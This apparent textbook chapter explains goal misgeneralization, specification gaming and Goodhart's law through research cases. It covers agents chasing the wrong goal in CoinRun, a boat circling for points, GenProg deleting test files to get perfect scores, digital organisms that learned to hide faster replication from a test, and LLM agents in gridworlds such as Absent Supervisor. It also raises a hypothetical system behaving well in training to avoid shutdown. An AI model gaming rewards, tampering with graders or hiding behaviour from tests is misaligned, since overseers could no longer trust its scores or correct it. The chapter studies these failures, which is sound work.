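CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave their agent 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. They trained it on 100,000 levels, each with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally went past it to the end of the level.

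An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it by accident in many levels, so its score has to be compared with a baseline. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment, and their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a simple script that only moved and jumped to the right. They suggest that the agent's small advantage may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent's average reward hardly changed. The coin therefore seems to have had little or no influence on what the agents did.

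Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Agents trained with random placement in just 2% of levels missed the coin far less often, and higher percentages reduced the misses further. Shah and colleagues kept the coin near the end of the level but varied its position within the last 20%. Their agent then collected coins anywhere in the test levels.

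### Keys, shields and a misleading partner

In CoinRun, going right always led to the coin during training. Langosco and colleagues also tested a maze game in which the two goals, collecting keys and opening chests, only roughly coincided. Each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

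Researchers designed those tests to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues describe a case that arose in an agent built for another purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each time, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order often visited the spheres too, and the agent learned to follow it. When Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent still followed, despite repeated penalties, and scored far worse than it would have by moving at random.

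The agent could observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following the partner. Training never rewarded following itself, but it did include a separate loss for predicting the partner's position, which may have made the partner more prominent in what the agent learned.

In another example from Shah and colleagues, the environment changes only because the agent operates for longer than it did in training. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster. It was trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, and tested in episodes of 200. Later in the test episodes, it had usually destroyed the monsters, but it kept collecting shields and neglected the apples. An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps, long enough to experience a world without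 monsters, did not have this problem.

### Why a correct reward is not enough

The general argument runs as follows:

1. The rewards given in training fit several goals.
2. Training settles on one of them, and nothing guarantees that it is the intended one.
3. The skills learned in training carry over to new situations.
4. So where the goals require different actions, the system may work competently for the wrong end.

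Shah and colleagues show how easily several goals can fit the same choices, using an assistant that learns from Alice's past choices of flight. Alice values a flight at −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 if it flies at night. She chooses a direct night flight costing 7, which she values at −10, over a one-stop night flight costing 4 (−12) and a one-stop day flight costing 8 (−13). An assistant that learned the weights +1, −5 and +2, as if Alice liked expensive flights and night flights, would make the same choice, because it would value the three flights at 9, 1 and 3. But if the options were a direct day flight costing 4 and a direct night flight costing 9, Alice would take the day flight (−4 against −12), while the assistant would book the night flight (11 against 4).

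The goal an agent learns depends on the learner's inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues expect this bias to favour goals that rely on simpler features or that the agent achieves more often, as with keys. Beyond that, the learned goal is hard to predict. They trained one agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in similar mazes with coloured crosses, diamonds and rings.

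Earlier training also matters. Brown and Young trained most of their agents in two stages, with a different goal object in each, and found that attractions from the first stage persisted after the second. They explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the goal object's features until they add up to a fixed level. Suppose that level is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red diamond makes red worth 2 and diamond worth 2. A red cross then starts at 2, so training on it adds only 1 to red and 1 to cross. The agent would then choose a blue diamond over a blue cross, although its latest training was on crosses.

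When Brown and Young fitted the full model only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the choices of agents with two stages. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order probably accounts for little of the variation.

Skills carry over when training is varied enough to require them. CoinRun's levels had different layouts and enemies, so the agent had to learn to get past obstacles in general instead of memorising a sequence of moves. But the coin was always at the end of the level, so this variety did not distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end.

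*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) derives how rare the situations that reveal an unintended goal must be for training to permit that goal. Rewards are scaled so that the return in any level lies between 0 and 1, and α is the share of training levels in which pursuing the unintended goal can reduce the agent's reward. An agent with the unintended goal loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training rarely finds the exact optimum. If it stops anywhere within ε of the best average return, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at this agent. For example, if the unintended goal can reduce reward in 1% of levels and training gets within 0.02 of the best average return, the objective does not rule out the unintended goal.

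This theorem shows only that the failure is possible. It is much less clear how often it happens in practice, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their examples are little evidence of this because they were deliberately designed. They also extend the argument to a hypothetical system that behaves well in training because it knows its developers would otherwise shut it down. It would earn the same rewards as a system with the intended goal, so developers could not use the rewards to tell the two apart. None of the experiments above involved such a system.

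### Was the specification correct?

One could object that the designers misspecified the cleaning robot's goal by choosing fifty homes that were so alike. The same objection applies to CoinRun, where reaching the end of a level also meant getting the coin in all 100,000 training levels.

Researchers have debated this using the terms outer misalignment, where the reward is at fault, and inner misalignment, where a sound reward produces the wrong goal. The blog post *Pop quiz* reports a test of these terms on more than ten full-time alignment researchers. Most of them classed one scenario as outer misalignment, but almost all classed the same scenario as inner misalignment when it included more information. The post argues that sorting failures into these categories is misguided.

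Asking how the grader would have scored the unwanted behaviour helps designers decide what to fix, but a score the agent never received cannot have affected what it learned. *Outer vs inner misalignment* therefore suggests classifying failures by their main cause, either incorrect rewards during training or the inductive biases that determine how the policy generalizes.

The cause can also be hard to establish. InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it learned from harmless questions, where informative answers were right, to be informative. But its developers had told raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so some raters may have rewarded harmful answers. One developer guessed that raters scored such answers inconsistently, in which case both causes could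 have contributed.

*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* proposes explicitly dividing responsibility between the reward function and the training process. Under any natural division, the fault in CoinRun was in its set of levels, not its reward function. The objection therefore refutes the claim that the whole specification was correct, but not the narrower claim that the reward was correct. The narrower claim matters in practice because designers who checked every reward in CoinRun would have found nothing to fix.

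### A goal or a habit?

A habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles would produce the same behaviour in CoinRun as a goal of reaching the end, so it is unclear what justifies saying that the network has any goal.

Shah and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. They count behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing some task well. The system doesn't need to have desires or represent the goal internally.

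This standard admits some doubtful cases. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which it evaluated expressions such as x + y − 3 after asking for the values of x and y. When they asked it for 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. They describe its goal as asking at least one question first. One could equally say that it copied the pattern of the examples, and calling this a goal seems to add nothing.

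Langosco and colleagues propose a stricter test, which compares two explanations of a path through an environment. One is that an agent was pursuing a goal, averaged over the possible goals. The other is that a fixed rule chose each move based on what lay immediately ahead. On a small grid, the test gave efficient routes to the wrong destination a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and gave mostly random wandering about 0.07. But a script generated these paths, so the result checks the definition and does not show that a trained network has goals. The probability also depends on which fixed rules one allows, and the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in complex environments.

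Testing an agent in a changed situation can at least rule out some descriptions of its goal. Langosco and colleagues' agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The researchers then made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The goal of reaching the wall therefore fits the critic's estimates but not the actor's behaviour, which looks much like a habit of moving right.

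Brown and Young provide better evidence that agents can have something like preferences. They tested 108 agents that had trained with only one object in the maze at a time, offering them every pair from a set of 24 objects. Unrelated habits could easily have produced circular choices, in which an agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Instead, a single score for each object predicted with 89.73% accuracy which object an agent would choose more often from an unseen pair. That makes it reasonable to speak of preferences, though a simple attraction to certain shapes and colours could produce them without any planning.

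Calling what these agents learned a "goal" or a "habit" makes little difference to predicting what they will do. The distinction would matter more for a system that plans, because it could pursue its goal by means that never appeared in training, whereas a habit would probably break down.

### Variety, candidate rewards and outside judges

The most direct remedy is to train in situations where the intended and unintended goals require different actions. This worked in CoinRun and for the agent that collected shields, but a little variety is not always enough. When Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region in one corner of a maze, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Designers also have to know which features to vary, and few would have thought to include a pandemic in training data before COVID-19. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling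 assistant that learned before the pandemic to book restaurants for Alice's meetings and keeps booking them when she would prefer video calls.

Another approach is to keep several candidate rewards. Armstrong and colleagues let their agent collect images from 50 of the new CoinRun levels, without any rewards. Their algorithm compared these with the training images and produced two candidates, one corresponding to getting the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end. An agent can then pursue the average of the two, or a person can choose between them by looking at one sample image for each.

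| Policy | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that always goes right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| Agent pursuing the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| Agent pursuing the candidate a person chose | 71.70% |

The best agent improved on the ordinary one but still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The algorithm is proprietary, and the company that owns it ran the test. Unlike the ordinary agent, the best agent trained further in the new kind of level, using its chosen candidate as the reward, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from having two candidates.

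*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to judge an agent's behaviour in mazes. The researchers partly trained the agent in mazes with the cheese near one corner, then showed GPT-4 samples of its behaviour and asked how it might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, GPT-4's answers identified that the cheese and its location were confounded. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, had GPT-4 compare pairs of the resulting paths, and trained a reward model on the results. The agent finished its training in the original mazes with that reward model.

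This improved generalization for seven of the ten sizes of region where the cheese could appear, and made no difference for the other three. It did not help when the cheese was always in the same spot, because nothing in those mazes distinguished reaching the cheese from reaching that spot. GPT-4 was 77% accurate at judging whether a path reached the cheese, compared with 50% for guessing, but it could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. So a judge may be useful without being able to do the task. Current models would probably judge better, but someone would still have to create mazes that reveal the agent's mistake.

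### Training where regret is greatest

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a way to automatically find situations that reveal when an agent has learned the wrong goal. An agent's regret on a level is the highest possible return minus the return the agent achieves. In minimax regret training, an adversary selects the levels where the agent's regret is greatest, and the agent learns to reduce it.

If an agent always goes to the corner of a maze, and the cheese is somewhere else in 1% of levels, its average loss in ordinary training is at most 0.01. The adversary would select mostly levels from that 1%, so the loss could approach 1.

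Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ideal training of this kind prevents the failure. If the agent can observe the whole level, a perfect policy has zero regret in every level. A policy within ε of that ideal loses at most ε on average under any mix of levels, including any it encounters after training.

They tested practical versions in three small maze games, one of them based on keys and chests. With ordinary training, agents learned the wrong goal in two of the games unless at least about 10% of the levels separated the goals. In the third game, about 1% was enough. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of the levels separated the goals. The strongest version stores high-regret levels, makes small changes to them and uses a maze-solving program to calculate the best possible return exactly. It performed well in all three games even when only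 one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

Outside toy games, there is usually no program that calculates the best possible return, so the practical alternative is to estimate it from the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. In the keys-and-chests game, this worked so badly that ordinary training did better than the most flexible regret-based method. High returns are hard to reach by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low and the adversary missed the levels that mattered.

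The method also requires that designers can generate the revealing levels and that the reward is correct in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a reward function may be wrong in rare cases. An agent that behaved as intended in such a case would appear to have high regret, so the adversary would keep training it there until it learned to exploit the error.

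## Meeting the letter of a reward and missing its purpose

A reward that is wrong in only a few situations can still determine what a system learns, because training moves behaviour towards whatever earns reward. The cleaning robot's use of the towel was an example of specification gaming, which researchers also call reward hacking when a system games a reward or score.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, report collecting around 60 examples. The list *Specification gaming examples in AI* describes the category as somewhat vague but includes only clear hacks. A cleaning robot that misses a corner, for example, has done its job badly without gaming its reward.

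Designers can make this possible by adding an intermediate reward that the agent can collect forever, choosing a measure that can rise without the intended outcome, or training the system in a flawed simulator.

### A boat race without a finish

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent whose reward was its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that an agent with a high score would finish the race.

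Instead of finishing the race, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but scored 20% more than human players on average. Most people try to finish the race, so the higher score doesn't mean the agent raced better.

If the game lasts long enough, an agent that circles the lagoon scores more points than a boat that finishes the course. Suppose the full course has 30 targets, which a boat can hit once each, and each circle of the lagoon hits 3. After ten circles the agent has as many points as a boat that finished, and the eleventh puts it ahead.

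### The bicycle that rode in circles

Reward shaping is the practice of adding small rewards for progress to guide learning. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) needed it in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* because their agent had to learn to balance on a bicycle while also learning to ride it to a particular place.

"Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping" (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Early experiments rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that brought it nearer the goal and losing none on the rest. Circles of a certain size are also very stable on a bicycle, which probably made them easier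 to learn.

A simplified version shows how circling can earn more reward than reaching the goal. Suppose the goal is 50 metres away, reaching it earns 10 points, and the designers add a point for every metre gained but deduct nothing for metres lost. The discount factor is γ = 0.9. A rider who heads straight for the goal at 10 metres a step gets 10 points on each of five steps and another 10 on arrival, for a return of about 47.5. A second rider repeats a four-step loop that takes it to 40, 50, 60 and then back to 50 metres from the goal. It gains 10 metres on the first and fourth steps, so the first lap is worth 10 + 0.9³ × 10 = 17.29 points. If it circles forever, its return is about 50.3.

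### Shaping that cannot pay for a loop

The obvious repair is to take points away for metres lost. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general result of this kind. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A step from state s to state s′ then earns its ordinary reward plus

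γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding this term leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses. To see why, add up the extra rewards over a whole run, discounting each one:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The later potentials cancel in the same way, leaving only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) after n steps. If the potentials stay within fixed limits and γ is below 1, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero as n grows. The total therefore approaches −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run began. Shaping adds this same amount to the return of every policy, so it cannot change which policy is best.

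For the bicycle, let the potential be the number of metres by which it is closer to the goal than at the start. The loop now earns nothing:

| Step | Φ before | Φ after | Extra reward | After discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −9 |
| 3 | 0 | −10 | −9 | −7.29 |
| 4 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 7.29 |

The direct ride earns no extra reward overall either. If the run ends on arrival, the designer has to set the final potential to zero, so the last step cancels all the extra reward from the earlier steps. The direct rider keeps the 10 points for arriving, worth about 6.6 after discounting, while the circling rider gets nothing. The shaping still helps during training, because a first step towards the goal earns 9 points and a first step away loses 9, which guides the agent long before it first reaches the goal.

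Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus that lacks this form may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known bugs in shaping to such bonuses. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later characterised all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies.

The theorem shows that shaping does not change which policies are best for the underlying reward, even when that reward is wrong. Krakovna and colleagues describe the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward, but the agent's entire reward was the score. Rewriting the points for targets as differences in potential would have made circling in the lagoon for points worthless, but OpenAI would still have needed to add a reward for finishing the race.

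The theorem also does not cover whether or how training reaches the best policy. Suppose the goal lies across a river and the potential is based on the straight-line distance to it. Riding to a distant bridge would lose points at first, so an agent might learn to wait on the near bank, although crossing the bridge would give it a higher return.

### Measuring the wrong part of the brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. In the account by Krakovna and colleagues, the reward was the height of the red brick's bottom face when the arm was not touching the brick. The designers expected the arm to lift the red brick onto the blue one, which would raise that face. The arm turned the red brick upside down, which also raises its bottom face,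 by the full height of the brick. (Popov and colleagues themselves locate the error in an intermediate reward for grasping, calculated from the wrong point on the brick.)

A fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. Krakovna and colleagues note that it is easy to leave out one of these conditions. People picture a stacked brick the right way up, so they may not think to specify that.

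Popov and colleagues could not simply drop the intermediate rewards, because an agent rewarded only for stacking made no progress from the normal starting position. But when they started practice runs at random points along successful attempts by an already trained policy, the reward for stacking alone was enough. This method removes the need to choose intermediate measures, provided someone or something can already do the task.

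Correcting a measure can also open a new loophole. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, which make randomly altered copies of candidate designs, score them with a fitness function, and copy the best ones again. The fitness function serves the same purpose as a reward.

In one anecdote, Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some high scorers were tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures' scores improved nearly tenfold, but these were long poles with a heavy head. They kicked the foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air without a jump.

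### Faults in the simulated world

Sometimes the measure is reasonable, but the simulator calculates it wrongly. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved programs to control the brakes that bring an aircraft to a stop when it lands on a carrier. The fitness function rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the programs to need many generations to learn to brake smoothly, but nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. The programs were applying forces too large for the computer to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded these as zero, so the calculated stress was very low. (Similarly, a counter that can hold only the numbers 0 to 255 goes back to 0 when it should reach 256.)

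Other searches exploited simulator errors that supplied free energy. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft-bodied robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. They wanted ways of moving that would obey ordinary physics. Some robots evolved down to a few cells, and the resulting time steps were so long that their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out, and repeated pushes drove the robots across the floor. To prevent this, the researchers had to change the damping, the minimum size and the calculation of the time step.

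Krakovna and colleagues argue that such faults are also relevant outside simulators, because the underlying problem is a false assumption about the system's surroundings, which designers can make anywhere. Their example is a program that manages real traffic, whose designers might assume that the road network's software has no security holes.

Designers also commonly assume that a system cannot interfere with its own grader. GenProg, an evolutionary program that repairs faulty software, was scored on how closely a repaired program's output matched the correct output stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, after which the scoring code gave perfect marks to that candidate and all its rivals. This is reward tampering, or raising a score by changing the grader or its inputs. On another task, GenProg had to fix a sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order.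 It made the program always return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order and so passed the tests without altering them. Human graders can be fooled too. In one case, a simulated robot hand only appeared to its raters to be grasping an object.

These collections are good evidence that such failures happen in many kinds of system, but they cannot show how often. Lehman and colleagues selected surprising anecdotes from 90 submissions, and people had little reason to submit runs in which a creature learned to walk as intended.

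### How a search finds loopholes without looking for them

An evolutionary search varies the candidates, compares their scores and keeps the best, so it can appear to cheat without any information about what its designers want. Lehman and colleagues point out that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task, so random changes are likely to reach the loophole first.

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures, selecting them for their average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would develop limbs or crawl like snakes, but they became tall and rigid and fell over. Suppose one random design in 1,000 falls fast enough to score well and one in a million can walk. Among 10,000 random designs, about ten would score well by falling, and there would be only a 1% chance that any could walk. The search would then copy and improve the designs that fall. Sims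 fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

Even behaviour that looks like deliberate deception can arise this way. Charles Ofria wanted to prevent the digital organisms he was studying from evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and removed any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. The population's replication rate still rose after a while. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

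Ofria then randomised the inputs, but some organisms evolved to perform their speed-increasing tasks only some of the time. An organism that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still gain speed afterwards. The test removed organisms that were visibly fast, so the fast ones that survived were those whose speed it had not detected, and none of them had to understand that it was being tested. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each family line and removing organisms that replicated faster than their ancestors.

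A stronger search can make matters worse. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a small error that a weaker one would miss. The weaker algorithm may then end up closer to what the designers intended. (The theory of proxies examines when raising a measure begins to lower the true goal.)

### When is an unexpected solution gaming?

In its second game against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that surprised human experts. It was as unexpected as the flipped brick, but it helped AlphaGo win, which was what its designers wanted. A surprising solution is therefore not always gaming. The reward alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because it favoured both. Telling them apart requires comparing the behaviour with the designers' purpose, and Krakovna and colleagues admit that they have no objective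 way to do this. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable.

Lehman and colleagues treat some of the surprising results they describe as legitimate. One research team searched for many ways a six-legged robot could walk, so that it could keep moving after damage. The search covered every combination of how often each foot touched the ground, including one in which no foot ever did. The team thought walking this way was impossible, but the search produced a robot that turned onto its back and walked on its elbows. This seems like a fair solution because a robot with damaged feet could use it.

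Whether a behaviour counts as gaming can depend on what the person judging it wants. One team disabled a robot's gripper, expecting the arm would only be able to push a box clumsily around a table. The search algorithm found a way of hitting the box that forced the gripper open and wedged the box inside. This defeated the purpose of the experiment, but it would probably be useful to someone whose robot had a broken gripper.

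Designers of the same system can also disagree about whether a behaviour games the reward. Suppose two people are training a boat for CoastRunners, and one wants the highest possible score while the other wants to win races. The circling boat does what the first person wants, but the second would see it as gaming the reward. Studying the boat further would not show which of them is right. They have to agree on a goal before they can say whether the reward needs fixing, so it helps to state whose intention a behaviour defeats.

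Designers may also fail to anticipate a case. One search for better lens systems produced a design that beat the previous best by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Presumably nobody had considered a maximum thickness. This still seems to be gaming, because the designers wanted a lens system that could be built, and this one obviously couldn't be.

Other cases remain unsettled even after someone checks what was intended. Suppose a cleaning robot works faster by moving the family's shoes into another room, and the owner, when asked, has no view about it. The robot has not defeated any purpose, so it is more accurate to call the case unspecified. If the owner later decides that the shoes should stay by the door, the robot's earlier behaviour still does not count as gaming, because the owner did not have that intention at the time.

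### Language models in the gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of test environments from 2017, avoids disputes about what was intended by defining it with a hidden performance score. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted its nine environments to text and tested four language models from 2025 without training them on the tasks. Each model received a grid of characters, the symbol for its position, the four possible moves and its recent steps, and had up to 50 steps per episode. In five of the environments, the ordinary reward and the hidden score can differ. The table gives average results for two of the models.

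| Environment | GPT-5-mini: reward | GPT-5-mini: hidden score | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: reward | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 28.09 | 13.39 | 25.80 | 12.30 |
| Tomato Watering | 13.26 | 3.41 | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Sokoban (pushing a box) | 41.18 | 34.78 | 32.32 | 22.82 |
| Boat Race | 9.43 | 12.66 | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| Safe Interruptibility | −33.36 | −17.77 | −1.64 | 41.27 |

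Çağatan and Zhao conclude that specification gaming appears in these models without any training on the tasks, but the scores do not establish this. The prompts they publish do not mention a reward or describe the task, so the models had to guess what to do from the symbols in the grid. The models could hardly have exploited the scoring rule without learning how they earned points.

In Absent Supervisor, for example, the shorter path crosses a tile that carries a penalty. The ordinary reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always includes it. All four models preferred the shorter path whether or not the supervisor was there. A model exploiting the supervisor's absence would have avoided the tile when the supervisor was present, so these models seem to have ignored the supervisor. Ignoring the supervisor would also make the two scores differ.

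A good hidden score can be equally misleading. In Safe Interruptibility, a safe agent does not avoid or disable a tile that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile, marked with the letter I, for an item to collect.

Boat Race has the same weakness as CoastRunners. The agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. In one published episode, GPT-5-mini spent the final steps moving on and off a single arrow tile, although it had written that it was going back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

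To check whether vague instructions were to blame, Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct that its goal was to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, well below the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without being told the goal. They infer that vague instructions were not the main problem. But telling the model its goal closed more than half of the gap between the two models, and the rest may reflect a difference in skill.

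The box-pushing results may be more revealing, although Çağatan and Zhao give them little attention. If the text version keeps the original penalties of 5 points for leaving the box against a wall and 10 for leaving it in a corner, Qwen3-235B-Thinking's average loss of 9.5 points means it left the box in a corner in at least nine episodes out of ten. Nobody had told it to keep the box movable, and it did not infer from the grid that it should.

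The reward did affect behaviour when Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the environments. Before training, these models did badly on both the reward and the hidden score. In Boat Race, they learned to step on and off one arrow tile, and the two largest reached a reward of about 22 with a hidden score near zero. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models finding a rewarding move immediately and so never trying a full lap. Switching would also have gained them little reward, since Qwen3-235B-Thinking had earned only 24.07 by completing laps.

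## When pushing up a proxy lowers the true goal

Pushing up a proxy can lower the true goal even when the system finds no loophole. Suppose a cleaning robot spends a share a of an hour on the open floor and the remaining share, b = 1 − a, under the furniture. In each place, every extra minute removes less dirt than the one before, so the owner values the result at √a + √b. An inspector who looks only at the open floor gives the reward, so the proxy is √a.

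| Share of time on open floor, a | Proxy, √a | True value, √a + √b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 1.34 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the robot starts at a = 0.2, moving time to the open floor helps the owner at first. Beyond a = 0.5, the owner gains less on the open floor from each minute moved than they lose under the furniture. The proxy rises throughout, so it doesn't show when to stop. The inspector's scores are accurate and the open floor does get cleaner, but at a = 1 the owner is worse off than at the start.

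### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

This pattern is an example of Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. People now usually quote a later version by Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The law covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms.

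In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for noise that happened to raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates are probably better than average, but not by as much as their height suggests. This happens with any inexact measure, though someone who knows how noisy the measure is can expect less from high scores.

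In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches extreme values where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in a storm whose winds exceed its design limit. A formula that uses the gauge's readings to predict damage, and works in ordinary weather, will then underestimate the damage from such a storm.

In causal Goodhart, the designer's own action breaks the relationship between the proxy and the goal. For example, a planner might fill a windy area with windmills, which then slow the wind.

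In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different aims exploits the proxy. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

These mechanisms often occur together. The cleaning example is closest to extremal Goodhart, because anyone who watched the robot only between a = 0.2 and a = 0.5 would have concluded that the owner was always happier when the open floor was cleaner.

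### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about proxies that omit something people value. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the robot's proxy depends on only some of them. They make these assumptions:

- The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
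- A shared constraint, such as time or money, limits how far the attributes can rise together.
- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The proxy is continuous, rises with every attribute it includes and never changes, and the robot eventually pushes it as high as it can go.

If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it further to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

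That outcome need not be bad, because the minimum might be tolerable. The main theorem therefore adds two conditions. First, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be impossible or undesirable, typically because of diminishing returns. (Formally, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Then, for any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy eventually reduces the person's utility to or below that level.

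In the cleaning example, the robot cannot spend less than zero time under the furniture, so the true value never falls below 1. The loss could be far larger if neglected dirt kept damaging the floor. The loss also depends on where the robot starts. If it began at a = 0, where the true value is 1, moving to a = 1 would leave the owner no worse off.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but their proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. If none can go below zero, and the site starts with revenue and engagement at 2 and the other two at about 6.8, the total starts at 17.6. Optimising the proxy can first raise the total to 20, with all four at 5. It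 then lowers the total to 14.1, as revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and the others fall to zero.

The theorem holds whatever optimisation method the robot uses, but it describes only the eventual outcome, not how soon the loss begins. Wang and Huang later reached a similar conclusion by a different method. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), they proved that an agent under-invests in whatever qualities its evaluation omits.

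### Why almost every proxy is hackable

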